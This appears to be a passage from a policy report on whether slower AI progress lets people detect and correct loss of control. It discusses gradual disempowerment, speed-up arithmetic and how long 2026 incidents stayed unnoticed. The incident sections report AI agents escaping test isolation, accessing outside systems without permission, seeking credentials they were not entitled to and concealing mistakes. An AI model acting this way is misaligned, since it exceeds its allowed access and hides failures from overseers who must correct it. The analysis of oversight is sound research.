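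Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and getting society to adopt them. Narayanan gives the example of language models (an invention), AI code editors (a product), and people using those editors to build simple apps (early adoption). Each stage has its own speed limit. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption can lag decades behind the technology, because organizations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity.

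On this view, a capable system can do little until people give it power over something, which they usually do gradually. A hospital can let AI draft letters long before it lets AI choose treatments. Each small extension lets the system's owner see how it fails and then add checks, restrict its access or withdraw it. Companies whose products cause harm lose customers and face lawsuits. In a later article, "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts.

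Slower progress would also help people who work on safety. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the strongest version of this view and finds the case better than expected. If each generation of AI differs only a little from the last, researchers can expect much of what they learn from one to apply to the next. Extra time also matters for computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can help people repair weaknesses before attackers can widely exploit them. A slower loop could lengthen that period, provided defenders get the best systems first.

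Kapoor was still defending the thesis that AI is a normal technology in January 2026, in Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026). One critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that he and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. The disagreement is over whether gradual early effects make AI an ordinary technology in the long run.

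The policy side of the thesis depends on whether loss of control would be gradual and visible. Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which is society's ability to absorb failures from many sources. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Resilience makes sense for failures that stay small enough to recover from, but it protects much less against a failure that removes the ability to recover.

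Another difficulty is that the speed limits skeptics describe apply mostly to adoption. A hospital that takes 20 years to adopt AI has 20 years to learn how its own system fails, but its caution doesn't protect its computers from an agent that escapes during training at an AI company. Slow adoption also doesn't limit what a company can do with AI in its own research. Charles Jones warns that damage to one weak link can do great harm. Such harm could occur before AI becomes useful across the economy.

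### How slow a capped loop would be

Even the low ceilings that skeptics propose for the speedup would allow rapid change. Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.7 implies a fivefold ceiling, at which five years of progress would take one year.

If the ceiling applies only to software, and chips keep adding as much progress per year as before, which was half the total, overall progress would be three times as fast. By Davidson and Houlden's comparison, a feedback loop that skeptics would call capped could then produce roughly the gains from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT every year. If λ is 0.5, duplicated work would reduce the overall speed-up to a factor of about 1.6.

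None of these accelerations has to sustain itself. Even a single lasting speed-up would let a company develop several years' worth of models in the time its safety staff had planned for one or two years' worth. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic may already be such a speed-up.

Slow adoption of AI does not solve this problem. Suppose an industry takes four years to adopt a new system. At the old pace of progress, the AI it uses is four years behind the best. If progress triples and adoption still takes four years, the gap grows to 12 years of progress at the old pace. Most people in that industry would then judge AI by systems far weaker than those inside the leading companies. Bottlenecks in AI research therefore give society time to adapt only if they hold progress to roughly the speed at which organizations can change, and a bottleneck that merely prevents an explosion may not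 slow progress that much.

The public might not notice the acceleration itself either, since most people could not keep track of AI progress even before it sped up. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says the automation of AI research will take place "almost entirely behind closed doors" and probably not as one recognizable event. The essay compares the public to a bystander who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone in the car, but the bystander might see only two very fast cars.

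Two results from the models make early detection even harder. Mikhail Burtsev found that a loop can begin to amplify itself long before any acceleration is visible, and Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to coding and similar skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Neither early amplification nor a narrow acceleration would show up quickly in employment or economic growth.

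### Gradual capability and gradual loss of correction

The word "gradual" can describe how fast AI becomes more capable or how fast people lose the ability to correct it. The two need not go together:

| | The ability to correct AI disappears gradually | The ability to correct AI disappears abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities rise gradually | People hand over work and decisions until taking them back costs too much | AI slowly becomes able to defeat safeguards, and people find out only in a crisis |
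| Capabilities rise abruptly | A company quickly builds superhuman AI, but institutions come to depend on it over years | One system outruns every safeguard within months |

Bottlenecks on AI research make the top row more likely than the bottom one. They do much less to determine the column.

Gradual progress can still lead to abrupt failure, because safety can depend on what a model is unable to do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The protection that limited capabilities provide weakens as models improve, whether the improvement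 takes one year or ten, and it can run out without anything observable happening at the time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its assessment, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. A smooth curve on a benchmark would not rule that out, because the benchmark may not measure the ability that matters.

In their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control gradually from start to finish. Economies, governments and cultures, they argue, serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and writers and artists need an audience. When AI can fill these roles more cheaply, that need weakens, and so does the influence it gave people. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because they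 can pay their bills without taxing their citizens.

People could lose control gradually without a feedback loop in AI research or a system that plans to take power. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that refuses to use AI may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to rely on AI can therefore be reasonable for the person who makes it. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, as when companies that need few workers use their wealth to lobby for rules that favor automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to steer these institutions.

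Critics find the argument speculative. AI systems could manage a company or a ministry better than people do and still carry out people's wishes, much as a competent civil service does. People could also use AI to represent their interests and to warn them when they were losing influence. Critics ask which step would make this arrangement fail, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no measured threshold. Their paper gives stronger support for the claim that people could lose control without an intelligence explosion than for the claim that they will.

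In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why delegated work may be hard to take back. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get something done, people who stop using it have nothing comparable to use instead. A general worry about where AI is taking the world may not persuade any of them to give it up. A hospital that withdraws a faulty product is in a different position, because its staff still remember how to do the job without it.

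AI companies already show a mild version of this dependence. In OpenAI's survey, respondents typically said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents. They could still turn the agents off, so this is not a loss of control. But doing without them would already be hard, and slower progress would not necessarily make it easier. With more years of ordinary use, organizations could learn more about how AI fails, but they could also dismiss more of the people who could replace it.

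### The incidents of 2026 as a test of visibility

Until 2026, people could only speculate about whether anyone would notice a failing safeguard. That year, AI agents repeatedly exceeded the limits their developers had set. None of the incidents was a loss of control in the sense used here, since people stopped the agents or the test ended, but they show how long outsiders can remain unaware.

The most serious incident that OpenAI has described came to light in July. During internal security tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In June an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

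Anthropic's models also accessed systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases, all in security tests whose organizers had mistakenly left a connection to the internet. At least two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these actions affected real people and organizations.

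The delays varied widely. The next table also shows how much progress, measured in time at the old pace, would take place during each delay if AI improved two or five times as fast:

| Incident | Delay | At twice the pace | At five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model escapes on September 20; OpenAI discloses it on September 25 | 5 days | 10 days | 25 days |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal in June; the government learns in September | about 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
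| Claude model enters an outside system in January; Anthropic discovers it in August | about 7 months | 14 months | nearly 3 years |
| Earliest of six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 occurs in October 2025 | about 11 months | 22 months | more than 4 years |

The third delay is a failure to detect, whereas the other delays may include time when the company knew but outsiders did not. The table also omits incidents that nobody has found or disclosed, so the typical delay could be longer.

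The last row comes from *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In these cases, models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not entitled to, or put files on the public internet. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to an October article in Fortune. Most of the cases therefore became public months after they happened, even though the company had decided to disclose them.

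Anthropic's January case shows that a developer can overlook an incident in its own records. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It found the fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR, which suggests that outside scrutiny can help even before the outsider has read anything. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about the past, though the search relied on one of the company's own models to review the flagged transcripts.

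Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a hole in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It became less sure of its low rating for automated research because models had reached the top of its best tests, which therefore no longer show how fast models are improving.

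Outsiders may also get a better impression than the evidence justifies. Anthropic showed METR examples that it left out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report, so their conclusion is more about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about the models themselves.

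Outside evaluators have gained better access in some ways but not in others. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk of agents running out of control inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. By November, Anthropic was giving METR much deeper access to its research but redacting most of the evidence on how fast that research was accelerating. The two assessments covered different subjects, and evidence about acceleration is more useful to competitors. But acceleration is also what the public would most need to be warned about if the feedback loop were getting stronger.

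There is substantial evidence on the other side. The incidents did become public, mostly because the companies chose to publish them. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers many embarrassing disclosures, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, though Fried and Sabin report that the industry has no common standard and that complex cases can take longer.

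Public concern also rose. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes growing unease inside and outside the company after resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers and the reports about escaping agents. Employment was still high and most firms used AI lightly, so people noticed a danger before broad automation had disrupted their lives, which the four-step inference does not account for. They were alerted by a series of accidents, and a system that caused no accidents, or hid them, would not have given the same warning.

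### From warning to correction

The most encouraging evidence from 2026 is about how quickly a developer can act once it knows of a problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August and tightened controls across its research systems.

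On September 20, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume the training run involved and to start a new one with additional measures to keep the model to its task.

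The response also revealed that the mechanism for stopping the model had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company had found and repaired the weakness in about two months. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended nonessential training.

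Many security experts said that basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both inadequate controls and models that had improved faster than expected. To the extent the experts are right, the episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because familiar engineering can fix faults of this kind. But even a company with a large safety staff did not correct the faults until the models exploited them.

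Conditions favored these corrections because the failures were specific and the developer could both see them and stop the model on its own. A doubling in a company's research speed doesn't produce a similarly clear warning. Anthropic and METR, for example, disagreed on whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

There is even less agreement on how to measure the risk of loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no established method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on that test. She worries that companies and governments are discussing how to verify safety claims before anyone knows how to state them precisely. This uncertainty makes it easy for a developer to keep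 going and for rivals to doubt that they need to stop.

A pause by one company also helps little if its competitors continue. Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies in September, but Siddiqui notes that they may struggle to agree. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company admits that such safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. So far these are proposals, and the pauses of 2026 depended on the developer's consent.

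### When extra time is enough

A simple inequality shows what slower feedback contributes. Let G be the amount of AI progress between the first clear warning and the last point at which people could still correct the problem, measured in years at the old pace. Let v be the new pace as a multiple of the old one, d the delay before people with the power to act learn of the warning, and a the time they need to act. Correction succeeds if

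G / v > d + a

Nobody has measured G, so the values in the next table are only illustrations:

| Pace of progress | Time available if G is 2 years | Time available if G is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 24 months | 6 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 4.8 months | 5 weeks |
| 20 times | 5 weeks | 9 days |

If a government learns of a problem after three months, as in the Medicare case, and needs another six to agree on a rule and enforce it, it takes nine months to respond. With a G of two years, that would be soon enough if progress were twice as fast as before, but not if it were five times as fast. A company that detects a problem and stops its model within two weeks would act in time in every case except the last, where G is six months and progress is 20 times as fast. Bottlenecks that hold progress to five times the old pace instead of 20 therefore help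 a great deal, but so would prompt disclosure and a working stop mechanism.

The extra time does not help if G is zero. That could happen if the first unmistakable warning were itself a loss of control, or if models learned to hide their failures from the people and systems monitoring them. The delay d might also grow as models improve, because models that are better at research may also be better at concealment. In gradual disempowerment, a grows instead, because each year of dependence makes AI harder to remove. Even if a slow process gave people decades to act, they could be less able to act at the end than at the start.

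Of the four steps, the claim that bottlenecks make an extremely fast explosion less likely has the best support. Change could still be too fast for the economy to absorb, because the leading companies can use AI in their research years before other organizations have adapted. People may notice failures, as they did in 2026, if the failures are conspicuous, developers look for them, and someone outside the company sees the evidence. They can then correct course if they can still turn the systems off and can bear the consequences. A shortage of chips or slow experiments would only give them more time to put those conditions in place.
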